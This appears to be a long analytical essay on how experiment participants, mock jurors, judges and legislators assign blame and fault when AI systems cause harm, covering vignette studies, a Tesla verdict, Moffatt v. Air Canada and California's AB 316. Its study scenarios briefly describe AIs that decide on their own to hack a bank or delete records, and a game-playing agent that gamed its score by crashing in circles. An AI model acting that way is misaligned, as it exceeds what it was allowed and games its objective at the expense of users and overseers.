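In every role, the human gets 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI. The gap is widest for carrying out an order, where the human's freedom to refuse should count most, and narrowest for deciding to hack, where the AI has the most freedom. That pattern fits an explanation based on autonomy fairly well. But much of the human's extra blame seems unrelated to autonomy, because an AI that made the whole decision still got 20 points less blame than a person who did.

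### Adding a developer and splitting the system

Real lawsuits are usually about companies, so Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hacking, the developer had not tested it adequately, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it.

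Study 5 again left out the developer and described the AI as two parts. A language model interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carries them out.

| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders hacking, no developer (Study 2) | 87 | 47 | – |
| User orders hacking, developer present (Study 4) | 88 | 49 | 78 |
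| User orders hacking, AI in two parts (Study 5) | 93 | model 48, tool 50 | – |
| AI chooses hacking, no developer (Study 2) | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses hacking, developer present (Study 4) | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI chooses hacking, AI in two parts (Study 5) | 28 | model 70, tool 79 | – |

The developer got a lot of blame in both versions, and this partly reduced the blame on Brown. When the AI chose the hacking, Brown's score fell from 50 to 36 with the developer present, even though he had now behaved worse by leaving the AI alone and the scales were separate. The evidence for the fall is modest (p = 0.044), and the AI's score did not change significantly. When Brown ordered the crime, the developer's presence did not lower his score.

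Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring bad test results and for not testing properly. That may surprise lawyers, who usually treat ignoring a known danger as more serious than failing to check for one. But Brown's conduct also differed between the two versions, so the comparison is confounded.

Splitting the AI helped Brown even more. His score fell to 28, while the two parts averaged about 75, almost the same as the undivided AI. Participants blamed the tool, which did the stealing, somewhat more than the language model that directed it. Carro and Lagnado report that the split also lowered the AI's causal score from 80 to 69. But 69 is the score for the language model alone. The two parts average about 74, so the drop is only about half as large as reported.

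Someone in Brown's position, then, benefits when the story includes other parties. In the case of the deleted business records, the employee who typed "tidy the database" would probably look less blameworthy once jurors had heard about the developer's testing, but an employee who had typed "delete everything" should not expect the same benefit. Carro and Lagnado's stories have no deployer, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge the company between the developer and the user.

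### Is autonomy the right explanation?

Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought the AI had. They inferred the role of autonomy from the pattern of blame. Foreseeability or intention might also explain that pattern.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) did measure perceived autonomy. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member lending team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without being told which member was at fault. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. They did this even when they had to imagine being that human. In one experiment, the belief that the AI had less autonomy statistically accounted for the effect. In another, mind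 perception did not account for it. This kind of analysis can't prove that the belief caused the judgment, but the result is consistent with the bank-hacking experiments.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) varied the machine's abilities directly. In their third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot that killed a civilian girl during a raid. Some read that it had advanced sensors and needed less human oversight, while others read about a cruder model. The more sophisticated robot received more blame, 3.53 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.95 for the cruder one. Blame for the officer who ordered its deployment stayed at 5.0, and blame for its operator barely changed, whereas in the bank stories Brown's score dropped sharply.

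One result fits this pattern less well. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments with 780 people about a hospital's AI triage system that misjudged a patient, who died. In the first, a nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no role once the system was running. Participants held the AI about equally responsible in all three versions. Only their ratings of the humans (the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital's board) changed, and they changed a great deal when the nurse had no role. Whether the nurse had to approve decisions or could only intervene made almost no difference, although regulators and scholars care about that distinction.

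The triage result may differ from the bank stories because "autonomy" can mean either choosing the harmful act or working without supervision. The triage system made the same mistake in each version, and the nurse's role only affected who might have caught it. In the bank stories, people blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime. If this explanation is right, a company that removes human supervision from an AI system shouldn't expect people to blame the AI more. This is a guess, because no single experiment seems to have varied both kinds of autonomy.

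### A "tool" that shares responsibility

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people assign some responsibility to an AI even when they regard it as a tool. The study asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car approaches with priority. The driver's car has an AI assistant, either active or inactive, that gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

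After a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active. Yet people in every version of the experiment strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, which counts against the idea that a human-like voice caused the effect.

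The researchers then gave 194 more people the same crash with a warning device that had no AI. Responsibility did not shift to this device. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the device was active, but this drop was not significant in the main analysis. Since the device gave similar information and played a similar role to the AI, the difference apparently came from participants' belief that some intelligence was involved.

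Participants on average rejected the idea that an inactive assistant was responsible for a crash, but despite the 47-point rise, they did not clearly accept that an active one was. The driver scored 143 points more than the inactive assistant on a scale that stops at 100, so the inactive assistant must have averaged −43 or lower, and the active one no more than about 4, which is roughly neutral. When the driver avoided the crash, an active assistant got much more credit, scoring 137 points more than an inactive one and about as high as the driver. A company that advertises its AI's successes or plays down its AI's part in failures is therefore in line with public opinion.

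### Why the findings conflict

Some studies have found that people blame machines more than humans, others less, and others about the same. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado note in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* that people often blame automated vehicles more than human drivers, but blamed humans more in a study of aeroplane crashes.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. In Study 1 of the bank experiments, the AI got more blame than the user (78 against 45), but the two did different things. Study 3 made it possible to compare an AI with a human who committed the same fictional theft, and the human got more blame (94 against 74). Someone could cite these results to support opposite claims about whether people judge machines leniently.

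Blame also depends on how many parties made a mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both erred, they blamed the human more. The machine's combined score for blame and causation was 68 out of 100 when it filled both driving roles, but 57 when it was the main driver and a human was the backup, though the car did the same thing in both cases. This looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, but among people who had read no press coverage. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would go too easy on faulty automated cars, and suggested that federal rules might do better.

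*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also found that errors affected blame more than whether the agent was human or machine. Its three studies, with 628 people in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one of them more meant blaming the other less.

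This is hard to reconcile with the 20-point gap between a human and an AI that both decide to rob a bank. Perhaps theft is a special case, because people ask about a thief's motives and a human has more obvious ones. Or the gap may shrink when a story presents the machine as a fully independent actor, which is how Meier and colleagues interpret their results. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

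Finally, people may blame an AI no more than a human and still treat the company behind it differently. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, 298 people read about a patient who harmed herself hours after talking to either an AI therapist or a human helpline worker. They blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree. But when the human had been uncaring, participants blamed him far more than the founder who trained the helpline's staff. When the AI had been uncaring, they blamed it and the founder whose company had developed it about equally. So an AI's maker has a harder time shifting blame onto the AI than an employer has shifting blame onto a bad employee. This is the most relevant difference for a lawsuit, and comparing only the blame placed on the AI and the human would miss it.

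### How much of this is due to the name?

In the bank stories where the AI did the hacking, its blame ranged from 47 to 78 points, even though its name stayed the same. The stories differed in whether the user had ordered a crime, and it is sensible to blame him less when he hadn't. As far as anyone can tell, the AI's name explains very little of the difference in blame, so these numbers are not evidence that calling a system an "agent" moves blame onto it.

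The wording of the stories also changes along with the facts. Brown is called a "malicious user" only in the versions where he orders the hacking, and the AI is called "rogue" only when it orders him to do it. Some of his 87 points, and some of its 57, may come from those adjectives. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of autonomy, a study would need to give the same system different names at each level of autonomy.

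The first two studies by Dawtry and Callan, with 288 people in all, come closest to testing the effect of the name alone. They used 24 short accounts of accidents and changed only whether each involved an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a metal rod that the robot or machine is moving along a production line impales a car worker's shoulder. Participants blamed the robot about 0.3 points more than the machine on the seven-point scale, or around 5% of its range. Only the first study asked about the manager responsible for safety, who got the same blame either way. Even here the label is informative, since "autonomous" is a claim about what the thing can do, and a reader who knows nothing else about it would be right to take that into account.

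This may be why the label had any effect. Dawtry and Callan's accounts were only a few sentences long and did not explain what the robot had decided, if anything, so participants had to infer this from the name. Carro and Lagnado told people exactly who had chosen what. Jurors at a trial get an amount of detail somewhere between the two. In the case of the deleted records, arguing over "tool" and "agent" probably helps lawyers most if the logs are missing. If the logs survive and show that the assistant was told to tidy the database and then decided by itself to erase it, jurors have much less need to rely on the name.

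## The mock-juror experiment: where blame goes when an AI cannot be at fault

Participants in the bank-hacking and driving experiments could blame the AI. A juror in a real trial who thinks an AI was 15% to blame for a loss has to assign that 15% elsewhere, because an AI cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, tried to find out who receives that share. They use the term "blame leakage" for blame that shifts to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company that deployed the system.

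The experiment also keeps the facts of each case the same and changes only the AI's legal status, which the wording studies could not do. Jurors first treat the AI as an entity that can be at fault, then learn that it isn't one.

### Four accidents worth $100,000 each

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first had to pass a short course on "legally relevant fault", a simplified version of negligence with tests for carelessness, causation and foreseeability. The course used the example of a surgeon who operates without washing his hands and whose patient dies of an infection.

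Each participant then judged two of four stories. In every story somebody loses $100,000 and sues both the AI's user and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed the system. (There is no separate developer, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between the two.)

In one story, a fan uses AI and other software to fake an influencer's voice, and a scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband, who pays a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened. In another, a man with kidney disease ignores the AI's warning about a diet plan, adds a weekly fast that his friend suggested, and is hospitalized. The third follows a novelist whose editor uploads his unpublished book to a chatbot. Z Inc. trains the system on the upload, strangers extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.

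The last story resembles the deleted-records case, except that the victim was careless too. A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, which shares a server with his neighbour's electronics shop. The AI frees up space by deleting the neighbour's data without asking. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In Phase 1 the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In Phase 2 they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In Phase 3 they learned how the law uses fault to calculate payments and divided it again, while a calculator showed what each answer would cost. They could see their earlier answers throughout, so forgetting does not explain the changes.

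### Who blamed the AI

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. When each juror's verdict on each story is counted separately, the AI got some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts (25%).

How often mock jurors assigned the AI some fault depended heavily on the facts of the story. They did so in 40% of verdicts on the leaked manuscript and 37% of those on the lost data, where the system itself had done the damage. They did so in only 16% of verdicts on the fake kidnapping and 10% of those on the diet plan, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that Z Inc. had not caused the harm.

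Jurors who blamed the AI did not agree on what it was. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it hadn't checked with anyone, and gave Z Inc. no separate blame because the company wasn't directly involved. Another gave the AI 35%, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. Although both had read the same description, the first juror was thinking of something like an independent contractor and the second of a badly configured tool.

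Participants' general tendency to see minds in AI explained very little of this. At the end, they rated how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how much those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The planning ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with the fault participants had given the AI, and the feeling ratings had a correlation of 0.11. Neither differed clearly from zero. The feeling ratings could hardly have predicted much, since two-thirds of participants answered zero to both the pain and pleasure questions.

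The 36% figure probably depends on the form. The Phase 1 form listed the AI as a candidate for blame alongside two people and a company, which may have suggested that it could be at fault. Real verdict forms do not offer that option, so nobody knows how many real jurors think an AI could be at fault.

### What three jurors did with 15 points

In Phase 1, three jurors happened to give identical answers on the leaked manuscript: 10% to the author, 40% to Z Inc., 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues compared the three jurors' Phase 2 answers with two benchmarks.

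| | Author (victim) | Z Inc. (deployer) | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, with 15% to the AI | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Benchmark: deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Benchmark: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
| Juror P167, Phase 2 | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Juror P099, Phase 2 | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Juror P033, Phase 2 | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The "absorbing" benchmark adds the AI's 15 points to the deployer's 40. The proportional benchmark divides the Phase 1 shares of the author, Z Inc. and the editor by 0.85, so that they total 100 points instead of 85.

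P167 gave all 15 points to Z Inc., so nothing leaked. P099 kept the three parties in the same proportions as before, which meant 8 points leaked on the absorbing benchmark (2 to the author and 6 to the editor) and none on the proportional benchmark. P033 added 15 points to the author and 10 to the editor. On the absorbing benchmark, those 25 points all count as leakage, which is more than the AI's original share because Z Inc. also lost 10 points of its own. On the proportional benchmark, Z Inc. was 17 points short.

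Choosing a benchmark is close to choosing whether to call the AI a legal agent or an entity with no money, because an AI that cannot be sued resembles both an employee and a defendant who can't pay. Adding the AI's share of fault to the company's is how American courts generally treat an employee's fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury gave 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. Spreading the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault is how courts usually treat the share of a defendant who can't pay. In a 1983 California case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the damages.

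### How often blame leaked

On the absorbing benchmark, the deployer fell short in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI had received some fault, or 73%. The blame leaked to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. On the proportional benchmark it leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%: to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3. (The calculation is impossible for the two jurors who had given the AI all the fault.)

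The 73% figure overstates the problem because it includes people like P099, who only kept the other parties in proportion. It also includes verdicts on the kidnapping and diet stories, which account for about 25 of the 97 records. Z Inc. did nothing to cause the harm in those stories, so a juror who moved the AI's share to the user was arguably right.

The 27% figure is better evidence of leakage, but it counts movement in only one direction. P167 gave Z Inc. 8 points more than its proportional share, and nothing in the figure offsets that, so it doesn't show whether deployers did better on average. No group answered twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some jurors may simply have reconsidered. The 26 records are also only about 7% of all the verdicts. The effect looks real to me for a minority of jurors, but too small to assume it would decide a typical case.

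Still, the result extends Elish's moral crumple zone, because some of the blame reached the victim and not only the operator. It also suggests a limit on what a verdict form could correct in a case like Joo's video-company experiment. If giving an AI a personality does move blame to it from the company, removing the AI from the form would not necessarily return all of that blame to the company.

### How fault turns into money

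The cost of shifting a percentage point of fault depends on the state. Suppose the author's loss is $100,000 and the jury adopts P099's verdict, assigning 12% of the fault to the author, 47% to Z Inc. and 41% to the editor.

One set of rules deals with the victim's own fault. Under **comparative negligence**, the court deducts the victim's share, so the author is entitled to $88,000. Under **contributory negligence**, a victim with any fault gets nothing. According to the legal publisher Nolo, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. keep this rule, while about 35 states use a compromise in which the court deducts the victim's share up to a threshold of about half and awards nothing beyond it. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom calls this a "knife-edge problem", since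 a plaintiff who is 49.9% at fault may recover a lot and one who is 50.1% at fault recovers nothing.

The other set of rules matters when there are several defendants and one can't pay. Suppose the editor has no money. Under **several liability**, each defendant owes only its own share, so the author collects $47,000 from Z Inc. and loses the rest. Under **joint and several liability**, the author can collect the full $88,000 from Z Inc., however small the company's share. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, which was 51% in the experiment.

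The three jurors started from the same verdict, but their second answers are worth very different amounts to an author whose editor has no money:

| Rules | P167 | P099 | P033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% fault | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
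| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

Under several liability, P033's author gets $25,000 less than P167's. The third row has the biggest jump, because P167 put Z Inc. over the 51% threshold and P099 did not. Here, calling an AI something like an employee could change the outcome by itself, because adding the AI's 15 points to the company's 40 takes the company over the threshold. In *Spencer*, the combined 64% likewise crossed Pennsylvania's 60% threshold.

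Even if the editor could pay, P033's author would collect only $75,000. The author would have collected the same amount under several liability if the AI had stayed on the form as a penniless entity, with $40,000 coming from Z Inc. and $35,000 from the editor. The rule that an AI cannot be at fault therefore did not benefit this victim.

### Whether jurors bend the facts to fit the rule

Sympathetic jurors might shift a single percentage point of fault if it decides whether a victim is paid, and there is some evidence from real trials that they do. A 2012 study by Best and Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states that deny compensation to victims with 51% or more of it than in states without such a bar. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the states could explain the result.

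In Phase 3, a third of the jurors learned rules with no threshold, and the others each learned one of four rules with a threshold. Learning a threshold rule made jurors slightly more likely to end up on the side that favours the victim, by 3.9 percentage points when all four rules are pooled (p = 0.036). No single rule had a significant effect. Among jurors who learned a threshold rule, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not.

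Few jurors crossed the threshold. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had assured the editor that his upload was safe, which the story never said. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. None of the jurors who explained crossing the threshold mentioned the rule or the money.

The experiment tested some rules better than others. For joint and several liability, 58 of the 68 relevant verdicts had started with the deployer at zero fault, so jurors had plenty of opportunity to invent a little, and only two did. For contributory negligence, only 14 of 58 verdicts put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where dropping it to zero takes the smallest change, so I wouldn't conclude much about that rule.

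The jurors' fault percentages were also not very precise. When one party had more reason and ability to prevent the harm than another, jurors assigned it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical profiles, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. People seem much better at ranking parties by fault than at judging whether one was 49% or 51% at fault, which is the distinction the threshold rules depend on.

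### A proposed exception

Nguyen and colleagues propose that joint and several liability should apply whenever two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. The victim could then collect from the deployer even the share of damages that had shifted to the user, who often has less money. There is precedent in Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share but have exceptions for hazardous substances.

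The exception would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 records. It would also be harsh on some companies. A deployer only 1% at fault could owe $81,000 if the victim were 19% at fault and the user 80%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the cost could slow small developers, but think the incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

I think leakage is a weak reason for this proposal. On the proportional benchmark, blame leaked to the user in only 16 of 95 records. The stronger reason is that users often can't pay, which would be true even if no juror blamed an AI. If leakage is the worry, courts could address it more directly by adding the AI's share of fault to the deployer's, as they add an employee's share to the employer's. This would protect the victim as well, but it would mean asking jurors to put a number on the AI's fault and treating the AI as a legal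 agent for this purpose. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers for discrimination claims.

Any of these reforms would need better evidence than one experiment. The jurors were educated people who worked alone online and read a paragraph about each case, without hearing witnesses or lawyers. If they had deliberated, the others might have talked someone like P033 out of giving the author a 25% share, or P033 might have persuaded them.

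### When only the human is on trial

Most other mock-juror studies of AI put only one person on trial, so jurors cannot shift blame to another party. These studies test whether the AI makes that person seem more or less careless.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain case, but the share of people who sided with the patient varied. It was just over 56% when no AI was involved, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when an AI had caught it and the radiologist disagreed.

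When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right until somebody tells them otherwise.

The group's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, compared two routines for the radiologist. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a bleed. When he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had also read it once beforehand without the AI. AJMC (2026), a medical publication, notes that nobody knows yet whether reading the scan twice would help when the AI misses something.

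Agreeing with an AI also protects doctors who choose treatments. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) and added German participants. In the scenario, a cancer patient is harmed after a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

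| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The 1,202 American laypeople rated the doctor a modest 0.42 points more favorably when the AI's advice matched the dose given, whichever dose that was. In Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts, 248 physicians also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting the AI's standard advice than for accepting it (ratings of 5.31 and 6.03).

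Following an AI's advice can reduce a doctor's risk of liability, and rejecting it can increase that risk, without anyone saying that the AI was at fault. A patient harmed by a doctor who followed bad advice may then have to sue the hospital or the developer, and these experiments did not cover the liability of either.

Legal training evidently doesn't remove the effect of knowing that a machine was in control. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 American trial judges to assess an accident caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver. Although the circumstances and injuries were identical, the judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car and awarded more compensation when it caused the accident.

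### A real jury divides the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. George McGee was looking for a dropped phone when his car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Any blame the jurors felt towards the software had to go to McGee or Tesla.

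McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Some states let juries assign fault to people outside the lawsuit and others forbid it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, and that rule can matter as much as what jurors think about the machine. Tesla owed $200 million in punitive damages and about $42.6 million in compensation, which implies a total loss of around $129 million. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

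CBT News reported that the trial judge rejected Tesla's challenge to the verdict. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026) reported that the case was before a federal appeals court by July 2026, and that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to overturn or reduce the award.

In this trial, the system's name was part of the evidence for holding Tesla responsible. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that "Autopilot", a name that made the machine sound independent, misled drivers about what the car could do. Their main arguments, however, were that Tesla let drivers use the system on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive.

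## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that an AI acted on its own

The mock jurors could blame an AI because the researchers listed it on the form. In a real dispute, a company that wants to blame its AI has to persuade whoever decides the case, and Air Canada is the company best known for trying. The argument that the Civil Resolution Tribunal recorded in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was vaguer than the version journalists and legislators often repeat, in which the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

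### The refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The answer linked to another page of the website, where the policy did not allow claims after the trip.

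Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all sums here are Canadian), but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it later. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November, within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to refund the difference. It says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

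The Civil Resolution Tribunal is an informal body in British Columbia that decides small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone.

### What the airline argued

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada replied that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's interpretation of an argument in which the airline had compared the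 chatbot to its staff.

That comparison should have weakened Air Canada's defence, because employers are normally vicariously liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers. The argument works only if the chatbot is responsible *instead of* the airline, which is presumably why Rivers interpreted it that way.

Air Canada's employee could also have been making a clumsy version of a more ordinary argument, that the chatbot had no authority to promise a refund ruled out by the airline's tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions. Companies sometimes argue this about human staff, and airline tickets have long included a term that no agent, servant or representative of the carrier may change the contract. Air Canada did rely on its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so the decision doesn't settle what the employee meant. Rivers rejected the contractual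 defence for the same reason.

Rivers rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. He reasoned that a chatbot, although interactive, is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. Air Canada did not explain why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied.

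He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (His arithmetic contains two ten-dollar slips, both against Moffatt. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of $670.88.)

### Whether another name would have changed the award

The result would have been the same without the sentence about a separate legal entity, because the airline owed its customer reasonable care, its website gave a wrong answer, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. If Rivers had treated the chatbot as a legal agent, Air Canada would probably have had to pay through vicarious liability. Even if the chatbot had counted as a separate entity, the airline might have been liable for carelessness in letting it answer customers' questions.

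The decision depends in one respect on treating the chatbot as part of a website. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers could not say whether anybody had tested or supervised it properly. He inferred carelessness from the contradiction between two parts of the site. That inference is natural for a page that an employee wrote and should have checked, but less obvious for a system that composes a new answer each time, since a company could test thousands of answers and still miss a bad one.

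Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. A deployer with good testing records would have a better argument than Air Canada did and would not need to mention legal entities. The decision is also a weak precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court.

### California's ban on the defence

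The award was only $812, but the case had influence in California. In January 2025 Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced AB 316, a bill to stop defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm. The governor signed it that October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The rule is now in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Krell's original text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), covered only those who "developed or used" it. Adding "modified" made it clear that the rule also applies to a company that adapts somebody else's model.

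The section leaves other defences open. Defendants may raise any other affirmative defence and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". (An affirmative defence is one that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything they need to.) In the case of the $100,000 loss of business records, the deployer's options would look like this:

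| The deployer's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The assistant decided by itself to delete the records, so we are not responsible | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen that it would delete records when told to tidy them | Open |
| We followed the developer's instructions and kept sensible backups | Open |
| The developer should have made the assistant ask for confirmation | Open |
| The customer ignored our advice to keep its own copies | Open |

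AB 316 doesn't close the responsibility gap Matthias described, because the customer still gets nothing in a negligence claim if everyone was careful. It also doesn't prevent blame from shifting to the victim or the user.

A defendant might argue that the AI is itself the "other entity" whose fault should reduce the defendant's own. This would probably fail, because the section defines AI as a "system" and the argument would amount to the defence the section bars.

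### What the drafters were afraid of

Air Canada was the legislature's main real-life example of a company trying the defence, though the example was partly the work of Rivers, who rejected the defence. Several of the analyses that legislative staff wrote at each stage of the bill used it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) quotes a BBC article saying that the airline had called the chatbot a separate legal entity, and the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) repeats the quotation. Staff for the Assembly's privacy committee quoted Rivers's paragraph in full, but still introduced the idea as Air Canada's own.

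In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), staff called the autonomy defence "theoretical", found no sign that anyone had used it in California and thought it unlikely to succeed. A footnote reproduces an answer from ChatGPT to the same effect. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which staff prepared for the final vote, describes the bill as "largely preemptive". Defendants in AI cases had instead relied on the First Amendment, on Section 230, or on the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence or a defect. The law firm Baker Botts goes further than the committees did and writes that some developers have attempted the autonomy defence, but this does not show that it has succeeded.

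The bill's sponsors worried about how long it would take courts to reject the defence for good. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, one of the sponsors, argued that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace. Its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), adds that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so victims would have no recourse if the defence worked. The letter also describes a chatbot company, Glimpse AI, that declined to moderate conversations about suicide because this would censor its AI's "language and thoughts".

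Legislative staff were more concerned about causation. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs, an independent event can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and a defendant might argue that the AI's decision was such an event. The privacy committee's staff gave the example of a system that learned to play a boat-racing game and found it could score more points by driving in circles and crashing than by winning. They also asked whether the owner of a "rogue" AI might say that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as an employer can say of an employee. They thought the bill could matter when an AI does something its owner did not want and that nobody can trace to a human design choice.

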